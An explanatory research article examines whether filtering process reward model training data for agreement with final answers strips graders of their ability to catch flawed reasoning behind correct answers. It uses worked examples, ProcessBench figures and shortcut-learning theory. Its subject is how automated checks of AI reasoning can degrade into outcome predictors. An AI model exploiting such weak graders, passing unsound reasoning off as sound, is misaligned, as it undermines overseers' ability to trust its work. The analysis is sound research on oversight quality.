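# Do step-level graders lose independent information when their training data are filtered for agreement with final answers?

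## What do outcome graders and step-level graders measure, and how often do they differ?

Large language models usually solve a mathematical problem by writing a series of steps that ends in an answer. A grader is a second model that scores these solutions. Developers use graders to pick the best of several attempts, to supply the reward in reinforcement learning (training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely), and to check work that people have no time to read. An outcome grader predicts whether the final answer is right. A step-level grader scores each step for correctness, so it can give a low score to a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

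Labels for single steps are expensive and often wrong, so some developers clean their training data with an agreement filter, which keeps an example only if two signals about it match. If the two signals are the step-level grader's judgment of a solution and the correctness of the solution's final answer, the filter removes many of the grader's mistakes, but also every case in which the grader correctly found bad reasoning behind a right answer. A grader retrained on the remaining examples may learn to predict whether the final answer is correct instead of checking the steps. How much information the filter can remove depends on what outcome graders and step-level graders measure, and on how often right answers rest on wrong reasoning.

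### One solution, two verdicts

Take the equation 2(x + 3) = 14, and suppose that the solver, the model whose work is up for grading, writes three steps:

1. Expand the bracket: 2x + 3 = 14.
2. Subtract 3 from both sides: 2x = 8.
3. Divide by 2: x = 4.

The outcome (whether the final answer is right) is good, since 2(4 + 3) = 14. But the reasoning has two errors. Step 1 should read 2x + 6 = 14, and in step 2, 14 − 3 is 11, not 8. The first error makes the left side 3 too small, and the second subtracts 3 too much from the right side, so they cancel.

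Researchers usually call an outcome grader an outcome reward model (ORM) and a step-level grader a process reward model (PRM). In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained both to output "correct" or "incorrect" after every step, so only the training targets differed. The outcome grader's target at every step was whether the finished solution had reached the reference answer, while the step-level grader's target was whether all the steps so far were correct. For the solution above, the outcome grader's targets would be "correct" at all three steps. The step-level grader's would all be "incorrect", because a wrong step makes every later target "incorrect" too.

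Real solvers also produce such solutions. In one example from Uesato and colleagues, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the problem asks how many masks he uses every two days. The solver correctly worked out that he uses 6 a day, then wrote the nonsensical sentence "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and reached the correct answer, 12.

An ideal outcome grader passes a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning, while an ideal step-level grader fails it. A grader's catch rate is the share of these solutions in which it finds the error. Its independent information is what a reader who knows the outcome can still learn from its verdict about whether the reasoning is sound. A grader that passed every solution with a right answer and failed every solution with a wrong one would provide no independent information, however accurate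 it looked on a mixed test set.

### Where step labels come from

Human annotators are the most direct source of step labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), OpenAI's data-labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The company released the resulting dataset as PRM800K, which has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers supervised their grader only up to the first incorrect step, which made the comparison with outcome supervision simpler and kept labelling costs similar for the two methods.

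Even human step labels can depend on whether the solver can still reach the correct answer, as well as on what the step says. Uesato and colleagues asked their annotators to find the first "major mistake", which they defined as a step with incorrect information, or one after which the solver could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing it.

A cheaper way to get step labels is to give a language model the problem and the solution and ask it to judge each step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, labeled 860,000 solutions this way with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from their own company, Alibaba. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, instead place a mark for "correct" or "incorrect" after each step and measure the probability the language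 model assigns to that mark. With either method, the labels can be no better than the model's ability to detect errors.

The remaining source of step labels is rollouts, which require no judgment of the step itself. A model continues the solution from a given step several times, and the label records how often the continuations reach the known correct answer. Zhang and colleagues used eight continuations per step. Their soft label was the proportion that succeeded, and their hard label was "correct" if at least one did. The invented counts below show what such a label measures.

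| Last step before the continuations start | Is the step valid? | Continuations reaching the right answer | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 3 = 14 | No | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | correct |
| 2x = 8 | No | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | correct |
| A sound opening to a very hard problem | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0.00 | incorrect |

After the incorrect expansion, six of the eight continuations carry the error forward to 2x = 11 and get the wrong answer, x = 5.5. The other two go back, expand the bracket correctly and get 4. After the incorrect subtraction, all eight halve 8 and get 4. The soft label therefore rises from 0.25 to 1 across a step that contains an arithmetic mistake, because the mistake made the continuations more likely to end at 4. In the last row, the step is correct, but the model continuing from it is too weak to finish the solution.

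A rollout label estimates the chance of future success. In reinforcement learning, a model that predicts this quantity is called a value model. Zhang and colleagues argue that training a step-level grader on rollouts gives it the objective of a value model, although it is meant to judge whether the current step is correct. Gadetsky and colleagues note that some papers define a process reward model (PRM) as a value function, so the term "PRM" can refer to different quantities in different papers.

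The hard label is especially likely to pass a wrong step when the solution's final answer is right. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, at least one of eight succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸, which is 0.90 at p = 0.25, roughly the rate after the bad expansion. Every step of a right-answer solution has already led to the right answer once, so p is seldom close to zero if the model that continues the solution resembles the one that wrote it. When Zhang and colleagues raised the required number of successes from one towards seven, their graders got worse at both locating errors and choosing solutions. A stricter threshold also rejects sound steps that are merely hard to continue.

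### How researchers score a grader

Best-of-N is the older test. The solver writes N solutions to a problem, the grader scores them, and the tester takes the solution with the highest score and checks its final answer. In the notation of Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, the chosen solution is

y* = argmax v(yᵢ), for i = 1, …, N,

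where v is the grader's score. A step-level grader gives several scores per solution, and somebody has to combine them. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the grader assigns to each step being correct. If the three steps above got 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the whole solution would score 0.054.

The test checks only final answers, so a grader gets no credit for catching bad reasoning behind a right one, and can score lower for doing so. Suppose N is 2. One candidate is the solution with the cancelling errors, which reaches the correct answer, x = 4. The other is a tidy derivation with one subtle slip that ends in x = 5. A step-level grader that catches the bad expansion but misses the subtle slip will choose x = 5 and fail. A cruder grader that misses the bad expansion may choose x = 4 and pass. Zhang and colleagues also criticize best-of-N because a grader that correctly marks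 down flawed solutions with right answers can end up with a lower score.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a grader can identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and the Olympiad-level sets OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none. They did not label later steps because the correctness of steps after an error is debatable. In the solution to 2(x + 3) = 14, for example, step 3 follows validly from a false line. A grader's scores are usually converted into a predicted first error with a threshold. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for instance, the first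 step with a validity score below 0.5 is the predicted error, and a solution with no such step counts as fully correct.

The headline number is an F1 score. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the grader names exactly the right step, and b the share of error-free solutions that it passes. Then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the smaller. This matters because a lenient grader can look respectable on a plain average. When Zhang and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct to act as a judge on the OlympiadBench part, it passed 97.3% of the error-free solutions and located the error in 19.5% of the flawed ones. The plain average is 58.4 and the F1 is 32.5.

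The F1 score groups all flawed solutions together, whether their final answers are right or wrong, so a good F1 does not by itself show a good catch rate.

### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first broad comparison of outcome and step-level supervision on a language task, using GSM8K. They measured the "trace error" rate, the share of solutions with correct final answers in which human raters found at least one incorrect step. Their abstract reports that this rate fell from 14.0% to 3.4%, a drop that is easily mistaken for the gain from supervising steps.

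The 14.0% and 3.4% figures come from different systems. The 14.0% comes from earlier work by other researchers, who prompted Google's PaLM-540B with a few worked examples. The 3.4% comes from DeepMind's own 70-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning on human-written solutions, reinforcement learning against an outcome grader, and selection among 96 samples by an outcome grader. A matching run that used a step-level grader for both reinforcement learning and selection reached 3.8%. The 3.4% and 3.8% results are indistinguishable because raters checked only 200 problems per system and often disagreed. Depending on whether one rater or both had to see an error, the 3.4% could be anything from 0.0% to 6.8%, and the 3.8% anything from 0.5% to 7.1%.

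Comparisons within the 70-billion-parameter model are more informative. When the fine-tuned solver's answer was chosen by majority vote among its samples, 11.4% of solutions with correct final answers contained a bad step. The rate fell to 4.4% when an outcome grader chose the solution and 3.5% when a step-level grader did. Because all the solutions counted had correct answers, the outcome grader's scores must have depended on something in the steps. A solver trained directly on final-answer correctness, without human-written solutions, had a rate of 12.4% even with an outcome grader choosing among its samples. Training the same kind of solver on the outcome grader's scores instead gave a rate of 5.5%.

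Uesato and colleagues explain this with a measurement that surprised them. Across all steps in their validation set, the outcome grader's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally. But part of the gap may come from how the steps are labelled. In a solution that goes wrong at step 5, steps 1 to 4 have the outcome label "incorrect" and the human label "correct", and a grader that has not yet seen the mistake will tend to predict "correct". The step-level grader also started from the outcome grader's parameters, because there were only 1,560 annotated solutions to train it on, so the two were never fully separate models. Uesato and colleagues also warn that the result may be specific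 to this kind of mathematics, where incorrect steps seldom lead to the correct answer.

Lightman and colleagues moved to the harder MATH problems, with GPT-4 as the base model and far more human labels. With their step-level grader choosing among many sampled solutions, the model solved 78.2% of a held-out set of 500 problems. The step-level grader beat both the outcome grader and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of samples. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the training sets were not comparable, because the outcome grader had an order of magnitude more data and the step-level grader's data came from a deliberate search for difficult cases.

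They therefore ran a cleaner experiment with small models, using the large step-level grader in place of human annotators. All the small graders were trained on the same solutions, but some learned from the large grader's step labels, some from its whole-solution verdicts, and some from a check of the final answer. Step labels worked best. Whole-solution verdicts worked noticeably better than the final-answer check, although both give one label per solution. Lightman and colleagues attribute this difference to solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning, which the final-answer check marks as good. If they are right, such solutions are common enough on MATH to damage a grader's training, and the damage is visible even in best-of-N.

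To get the most from expensive labels, OpenAI mainly showed PRM800K's annotators "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which the current grader rated highly but which ended in a wrong answer. A grader trained on PRM800K has therefore learned what errors look like mostly from solutions with wrong final answers. Best-of-N cannot show how well that skill transfers to solutions that reach the right answer.

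### How often right answers rest on wrong reasoning

ProcessBench gives the fullest human count of right-answer solutions that contain a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues drew equal numbers of right-answer and wrong-answer solutions from twelve open models of the Qwen and LLaMA families, and the share of right-answer solutions with a wrong step rose steeply with problem difficulty. The last column below, calculated from their counts, shows the highest F1 a grader can get if it locates the error in every wrong-answer solution and passes every error-free one, but misses every flawed solution with a right answer.

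| Problems | Right-answer solutions | With a wrong step | Share | Best F1 at a catch rate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 98.3 |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% | 91.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% | 86.1 |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% | 79.4 |

On Omni-MATH, more than half of the correct answers had a faulty derivation. A grader that missed all of these faulty derivations could still score 79.4, higher than the 71.1 scored by the largest step-level grader that Zhang and colleagues released.

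In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues from the same Qwen team sampled eight solutions per problem from a single solver, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and annotated by hand a random selection of those with correct final answers. A substantial share contained process errors, and the share was again larger on harder problems. The two papers have several authors in common, so this is not a fully independent replication, but Wang, Yang and colleagues at Microsoft, using their own annotators, found the same rise with difficulty.

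A year later, a different group at Alibaba reported what sounds like the opposite. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare solutions to MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, with the reference solutions and judge the reasoning and the answer separately. Mismatches between the two judgments were "extremely low across all models". Their explanation is that a mathematical problem has so many possible answers that invalid reasoning will hardly ever reach the correct one.

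Problem difficulty explains part of the conflict, since the high figures come from Olympiad problems, which MATH-500 does not contain. Difficulty cannot explain all of the conflict, because ProcessBench reports 18.8% on MATH itself.

How often the graders differ also depends on the solver. On GSM8K, with one base model and one annotation procedure, Uesato and colleagues measured rates from 3.4% to 19.8%, depending on how they had trained the solver and chosen among its samples. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that on AIME, a demanding American school competition, general-purpose Llama models had much higher rates than models specialised in mathematics. The specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than the general one with 70 billion, which skipped steps and made unjustified assumptions more often. An outcome grader had picked these solutions out of 256, so they were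 not random samples. Zheng and colleagues found no clear outlier among their twelve solvers, but all of those were open models from 2024 or before. The models that Wang, Wang and colleagues compared across their tasks included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that can solve MATH problems easily is less likely to reach a correct answer by luck.

The argument from the size of the answer space is weaker than it looks, because a solver doesn't have to guess. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted the flawed right answers of a small Qwen model, trained on outcomes alone, into six types. The most common, with 34 of 131 instances, was using an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Other types included generalising from a few cases and numerical coincidence,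 such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, which is correct. In 21 instances, the derivation failed and the correct expression then appeared without justification, which the paper calls a "miracle step". To find out where these steps came from, the researchers had the model answer without any reasoning and checked its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. This pattern is consistent with the model having memorised answers in earlier training, which would work as well in a large answer space as in a small one.

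Mang and colleagues selected 32 problems on which every right answer from their small model had been unsound. Stronger models did better on these problems but still sometimes reached the right answer by flawed reasoning: GPT-5 in 4 of 29 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, and o4-mini in 12 of 25. Because the problems were chosen to provoke this error, the rates do not represent mathematics in general, but they show that capable models still make it.

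The remaining disagreement comes from differences in what counts as wrong reasoning and who decides. ProcessBench counts missing justifications as errors if they affect a solution's validity. Wang, Yang and colleagues count leaps in the argument and miscalculations that another error offsets, but let annotators overlook minor slips that don't affect the answer. The MATH-500 figure comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given the reference solution. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe a human check of 49 samples, but it covered critiques of paired responses, not mathematics. When Wang, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two large open models to find the flaws that humans had marked in right-answer solutions, none did well. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a stronger model, but it may still have missed some errors, which would make them seem rarer on MATH-500 than they are.

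*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much the rate of errors found in right answers can depend on the standard alone. They collected 237 solutions to very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with right answers, 24 (15.6%) contained a false step. They counted any false claim, even one made while exploring an approach that the solver then dropped, but did not count a plausible claim merely for lacking proof. Eight of the errors were in exploratory branches or were repaired by the solver, seven concerned side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the answer. Only two, or 1.3% of the right answers, undermined the argument for the answer. In one of these, the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The solver answered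 "down" on the grounds that an amplitude falls. The frequency does fall, but for a different reason.

Long reasoning traces, in which a model tries ideas and abandons them, widen this gap. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traced which steps feed into which in solutions from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, with language models doing most of the annotation. Of the erroneous steps, 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, 14.4% led to a wrong answer and 6.0% fed into a right one. These are shares of steps, not solutions, but they imply that rejecting a solution for any wrong step will reject many long solutions whose argument for the final answer is sound.

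Human experts also disagree about individual cases. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions because no three of up to five annotators agreed on a verdict. Among the MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators were unanimous on 59.4% of the flawed ones and 91.9% of the error-free ones. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, physicists and a separate panel of language models agreed on whether a solution contained any error in 79.3% of cases. When both named a step, they named the same one about half the time. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning. With this much disagreement, another adjudicator could shift a rate of 15.6% by several percentage points, and a grader's apparent failure to catch an error will sometimes be a defensible reading of the solution.

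## What does a filter for agreement with the outcome remove?

The effect of an agreement filter is easiest to follow if we treat every solution as either sound or unsound, though experts may disagree about some. Let P be a solution's true soundness, which is 1 if every step is valid and 0 otherwise. Let O be the outcome, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let G be the step-level grader's verdict on the whole solution, which is 1 if the grader passes every step and 0 if it flags at least one. The filter keeps a solution and the grader's labels for it only if G = O. It doesn't use P, because nobody knows P for most training data.

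Some developers filter on other pairs of signals. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, compared rollout labels with a language model's judgments of the steps, which has different effects from filtering for agreement with the outcome.

### Which examples the filter drops

Suppose a grader scores 1,000 solutions, of which 600 have right answers and 400 have wrong ones. All 400 with wrong answers contain an error, since valid steps from a correctly read problem cannot end in a wrong answer. Of the 600 with right answers, 60 also contain an error and 540 are sound. The grader finds an error in 320 of the 400 solutions with wrong answers and in 30 of the 60 flawed solutions with right answers. It also wrongly flags 27 of the 540 sound solutions.

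| Answer | Reasoning | Grader passes it (G = 1) | Grader flags an error (G = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | 513, kept | 27, dropped |
| Right | Flawed | 30, kept | 30, dropped |
| Wrong | Flawed | 80, dropped | 320, kept |

The filter keeps 513 + 30 + 320 = 863 of the 1,000 solutions, and their labels look much better than those of the full set. The grader's verdict is correct for 833 of the 863 (96.5%), compared with 86.3% of all 1,000. Of the 137 solutions that the filter drops, 107 had a mistaken verdict.

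In the other 30, the grader had correctly flagged bad reasoning behind a right answer, and the filter dropped them all. It kept the 30 flawed solutions with right answers that the grader had missed, and these are labelled sound. A model retrained on the kept data is therefore trained on 30 right-answer solutions with an unflagged error and none with a flagged one. A developer who has only G and O cannot recover the correct flags, because they are indistinguishable from the 27 false alarms, where the grader also flagged a solution with a right answer.

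The outcome also shows only that each of the 320 flagged wrong answers contains an error, not which step is wrong, so the filter keeps a grader's label even if it blames step 6 for a mistake in step 2. Error locations are hard to label without annotators. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports a very low F1 on ProcessBench for a grader trained on pseudo-labels, which are generated automatically.

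The example's rate of flawed right answers, 10%, is moderate. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports a rate of 26.28% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, based on Claude's judgments of about 2,000 samples. At that rate, and with the same grader, the filter would remove about 79 catches, and about 16% of the remaining right-answer solutions would be flawed but labelled sound. The rate can be high outside mathematics too. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that models asked to choose the better of two responses frequently made the right choice but justified it with a flawed critique.

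The filter also changes the balance of labels. Among right-answer solutions, the share that the grader passed rises from 90.5% to 100%. The share across the whole dataset, which a developer would usually check, barely changes, from 62.3% to 62.9%. The increase among right-answer solutions could worsen a known weakness of step-level graders. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that these graders often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps, and attributes this partly to training data with mostly positive step labels.

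### How much independent information the kept labels hold

Information theory has a standard measure for a grader's independent information, the conditional mutual information:

I(G; P | O) = Σ Pr(O = o) × [H(P | O = o) − H(P | G, O = o)], summed over o = 0 and o = 1.

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. The quantity in brackets is how much the verdict reduces a reader's uncertainty about P.

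Of the 600 right-answer solutions, 10% are flawed. A reader who knows only this has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about whether a given solution is flawed. The chance of a flaw rises to 53% (30 in 57) if the grader flags the solution and falls to 5.5% (30 in 543) if the grader passes it. An average of 0.374 bits of uncertainty remains after the grader's verdict, so the verdict provides about 0.095 of the 0.469 bits that a perfect grader would provide.

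The wrong-answer solutions add nothing to the sum, because a reader who knows the answer is wrong already knows the reasoning is flawed. The average over all 1,000 solutions is therefore 0.6 × 0.095, or about 0.057 bits.

In the kept data, the grader has passed all 543 right-answer solutions. A reader who knows the outcome can therefore predict the verdict and learns nothing from it, so the 0.095 bits fall to zero. If G = O throughout a dataset, then I(G; P | O) = 0, even if the grader that produced the labels never made a mistake.

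That zero applies to the labels, but a model trained on them could still do better. Because its input includes the steps, it can flag an error in a solution with a correct final answer, even though no training label marks such an error.

### Choosing data and choosing graders

Besides filtering data, developers can use agreement with the outcome to choose between graders, such as two prompts or two checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). Choosing graders this way directly penalises good step-level graders. The table shows the results for the same 1,000 solutions.

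| Grader | Agrees with the outcome | Correct about the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The grader in the example | 863 | 863 |
| The same grader, if it caught all 60 flawed right answers | 833 | 893 |
| A perfect step-level grader | 940 | 1,000 |
| A perfect outcome predictor | 1,000 | 940 |

Each additional catch lowers the grader's agreement by one point. A developer who ranks graders by agreement will prefer the outcome predictor to the perfect step-level grader, and will reject an improvement that doubles the catch rate.

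When data are filtered, the old grader's verdict determines which solutions stay. Nothing yet rewards the new grader for matching the outcome, so there is no such contest at this stage. The contest can return during retraining, because developers usually choose a checkpoint by its performance on held-out examples. If those examples have passed through the same filter, the outcome predictor matches all the labels, while a perfect step-level grader matches only 96.5% of them because it flags the flawed solutions that the old grader missed.

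### Two rules that fit the kept data

A model trained on the kept verdicts could learn either to find errors or to predict whether the final answer is right. Machine-learning researchers have studied this kind of ambiguity under two names.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but may behave very differently elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes what often results, a shortcut, which is a decision rule that works on the training data and similar test data but fails when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training,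 the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes, and a test set with the same arrangement could not reveal this.

Whether the filtered data are underspecified in this sense depends on the old grader. If it was perfect, the filter keeps 940 solutions, and a new grader could match all 940 verdicts either by finding errors or by predicting the outcome. With the imperfect grader of the example, the filter keeps 863 solutions. Predicting the outcome matches all 863 verdicts and finding errors matches 833, so the training data favour the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a structural failure, a separate problem from underspecification. Repeated training runs should then produce graders with similar defects. Under underspecification, runs that differ only in their random seed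 may produce graders with very different catch rates.

Graders do vary in this way. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, changing only the random seeds. Within each group, the standard deviation of accuracy on familiar data was between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. But on two of the three tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. These graders learned from human preferences and comparisons of meaning, not step labels, and their data had not been filtered for agreement with final answers.

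Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, came closer to the filter's effect by deleting the examples on which two rules disagree. In a dataset of land bird and water bird photographs, they removed every water bird on a land background and every land bird on water, so the background alone predicted the label. A pair of ordinary networks trained on the remaining photographs scored 34.8% on the combination of bird and background they handled worst. In another dataset, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and during training a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Conventionally trained models did no better than guessing at recognising the vehicle once these pairings no longer held.

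They also trained two-headed networks whose heads had to fit the training labels but disagree on new, unlabelled images. On the digits and vehicles, one labelled image from the mismatched pairs was enough to identify the better head. By analogy, the 30 discarded catches may help a grader far more than their 3% share of the data suggests.

### What error locations add

The bird labels had only two possible values, but step-level labels can have more. Gadetsky and colleagues represent the label of a solution with T steps as the position of its first error, from 1 to T, or as T + 1 if there is none. A ten-step solution can therefore have any of eleven labels, and correctly predicting the outcome determines only whether the label is 11. A grader can still learn where errors occur and what they look like from the 320 wrong-answer solutions in the kept data, whose labels a pure outcome predictor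 could not fit.

However, a grader could also fit all the kept data with a mixed rule that passes any solution with a right answer and searches for the error only if the answer is wrong. The catch rate then depends on how far error detection learned on wrong-answer solutions transfers to right-answer ones.

Suppose the retrained grader finds an error in 80% of wrong-answer solutions, as the old one did. If this ability transferred fully to right-answer solutions, it would also catch 80% of the 60 flawed ones, or 48, compared with the old grader's 30. If none of it transferred, the retrained grader would catch none of them, and if it went on to label the next round of data, it would label all 60 as sound. The retrained grader beats the old one if more than 62.5% (30/48) of its error detection transfers. It can improve on the old one because the filter removes 107 of the old grader's 137 mistaken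 verdicts, including all 80 wrong-answer solutions in which it overlooked the error.

A grader that reads the whole solution before judging any step can easily follow the mixed rule. In Gadetsky and colleagues' formulation, however, the grader judges each step from only the problem and the steps so far, so it would have to predict how the solution will end to follow that rule.

The filter can still distort what such a grader learns. Imagine a faulty step that appears in many solutions and is the only thing in them that the grader might flag. The grader flags it with probability c whatever the outcome, and solutions containing it reach the right answer with probability q. The filter keeps the flagged copies whose answers are wrong and the unflagged copies whose answers are right. The odds that a kept copy has a flag are therefore

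c / (1 − c) × (1 − q) / q.

The filter multiplies the original odds of a flag, c / (1 − c), by the odds that the solution fails. If the grader flags the step half the time (c = 0.5) and a quarter of the solutions containing it succeed (q = 0.25), 75% of the kept copies have a flag. If three quarters succeed, only 25% do. At c = 0.5, the flagged share equals 1 − q, the chance of failure that a rollout label estimates. So for a grader that reads step by step, the filter should mainly remove information about errors that usually leave the answer intact, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. The filter makes labels cleaner for errors that usually ruin the answer.

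*Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) gives indirect evidence of how large the gap in detection can be. Gemini 3 Flash checked 400 flawed solutions from PRM800K, half with right answers and half with wrong ones, and detected the error in 83% of the right-answer solutions and 93.5% of the wrong-answer ones. If transfer after filtering were as good as the ratio of these rates, 0.89, the retrained grader in the example would comfortably beat the old one. But Gemini 3 Flash had not been retrained on filtered data, and its instructions explicitly covered right answers with faulty reasoning. Errors that leave the answer intact may also be harder to see, which could explain some of the gap.

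Their small trained classifiers did much worse. Imran and Bulathwela fine-tuned two models, T5-small and BERT-base, to detect misconceptions in school students' written explanations of their answers. Only about 2% of the data were right answers with flawed reasoning. Both models detected at least 98% of the misconceptions that led to a wrong answer, but fewer than 58% of those that accompanied a right one. An exploratory analysis suggested that the models had partly learned to treat a correct answer as a sign of correct reasoning.

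Still, the classifiers had not become pure outcome predictors, which would have caught none of the flawed reasoning behind right answers. Their training data included labelled examples of such reasoning, which gave them help that a filtered grader would lack. The whole dataset covers just 15 questions, and two of them account for 71% of these examples, so the classifiers may have learned a few familiar wrong explanations. With 61 test cases, the catch rates are also uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way.

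### Which rule is easier to learn

When two rules fit the training data, neural networks tend to learn the easier one. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) showed this with a dataset of coloured digits in which colour and digit matched 99% of the time. Networks trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on a test set where the match no longer held, compared with 96.4% for networks trained on unbiased data. When the task was to name the colour, the same 99% match did almost no harm, and accuracy was 99.97%. Colour is easier to learn than shape, so the networks used colour as a shortcut to the digit but did not use the digit as a shortcut to colour.

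Nam and colleagues also varied how many training images broke the match. Networks classified 75% of conflicting test images correctly when such images made up 5% of the training data, and 28% when they made up 0.5%. In the worked example, the catches make up 3% of the data before filtering and none afterwards.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. When two features were equally predictive, the networks in the study preferred the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred the more available feature even though it was less predictive. The filter raises the share of labels that the outcome predicts correctly from 86.3% to 100%. This may also affect the outcome's availability,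 since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label rose.

It is less clear that predicting the outcome is easier than finding errors, because the correctness of an answer to a hard mathematical problem is not visible on the surface, as colour is in an image. To predict correctness without checking the steps, a grader must solve the problem itself, remember the answer or pick up on superficial signs of a good solution. That may be easy for a strong model on simple problems, or for any model whose prompt includes the reference answer. For a weak model on hard problems, checking one line at a time may be easier.

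Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that their outcome grader matched human step labels better than it matched its own training labels, which supports this second possibility. The results were similar when they counted only the final step, so the labelling of sound early steps in failed solutions cannot fully explain the finding. They also note that the effect may depend on how hard it is for the model to compute the answer with and without the written reasoning. The result may differ for current graders and harder problems.

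The amount of data can change which rule wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as choosing the rule with the lowest value of

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the cost in bits of describing rule p, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label because the rule fits imperfectly. More data makes a poor fit more expensive, so it can force a network to abandon a simple shortcut. The theory predicted well when small networks would switch between features in images of digits with added colours and watermarks: across their experiments, the predicted and observed dataset sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

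For filtered verdicts, this predicts that adding data will not rule out the shortcut. If the old grader was perfect, both rules have D = 0 however much filtered data is added. If it was imperfect, more data favours the shortcut. In the example, 30 of the 350 flawed solutions in the kept data are labelled sound. A rule based only on soundness needs about 148 bits across the 863 verdicts to encode those exceptions, while a perfect outcome predictor needs none. At a million examples with the same proportions, the penalty would be about 171,000 bits. A large enough filtered dataset could therefore push the model away from finding errors, even if that is the simpler rule.

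Marty and colleagues saw the same pattern in one of their experiments. Networks relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate dataset sizes. With more data, they shifted to the watermarks, which were harder to learn but predicted the training labels better. Their theory assumes that each rule uses separate features, but error-finding and outcome prediction overlap heavily. Pretraining also makes complex rules easier to learn, but nobody has measured by how much for graders.

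One proposed remedy for this bias toward easy rules does the opposite of an agreement filter. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) uses a small model to identify training examples that are slow to learn, then repeats or rephrases them so that the main model trains on them more often. If outcome prediction is the easy rule, the 30 catches would be among the examples to repeat.

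### Does information theory prove that the shortcut wins?

In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a theorem about solvers trained on a reward R for right answers. C is the reasoning a problem requires, S is a shortcut, and Z is the model's internal representation. They assume that on the training data the reward is independent of the reasoning once the shortcut is known (R ⊥ C | S), and that the shortcut is far easier to learn. They conclude that training favours representations with I(Z; C | S) = 0, which contain nothing about the reasoning beyond what the shortcut provides. For a filtered grader, the reward corresponds to the kept verdict, the shortcut to the outcome, and the reasoning to soundness, so the theorem appears to imply that training favours representations containing nothing about soundness beyond what the outcome provides.

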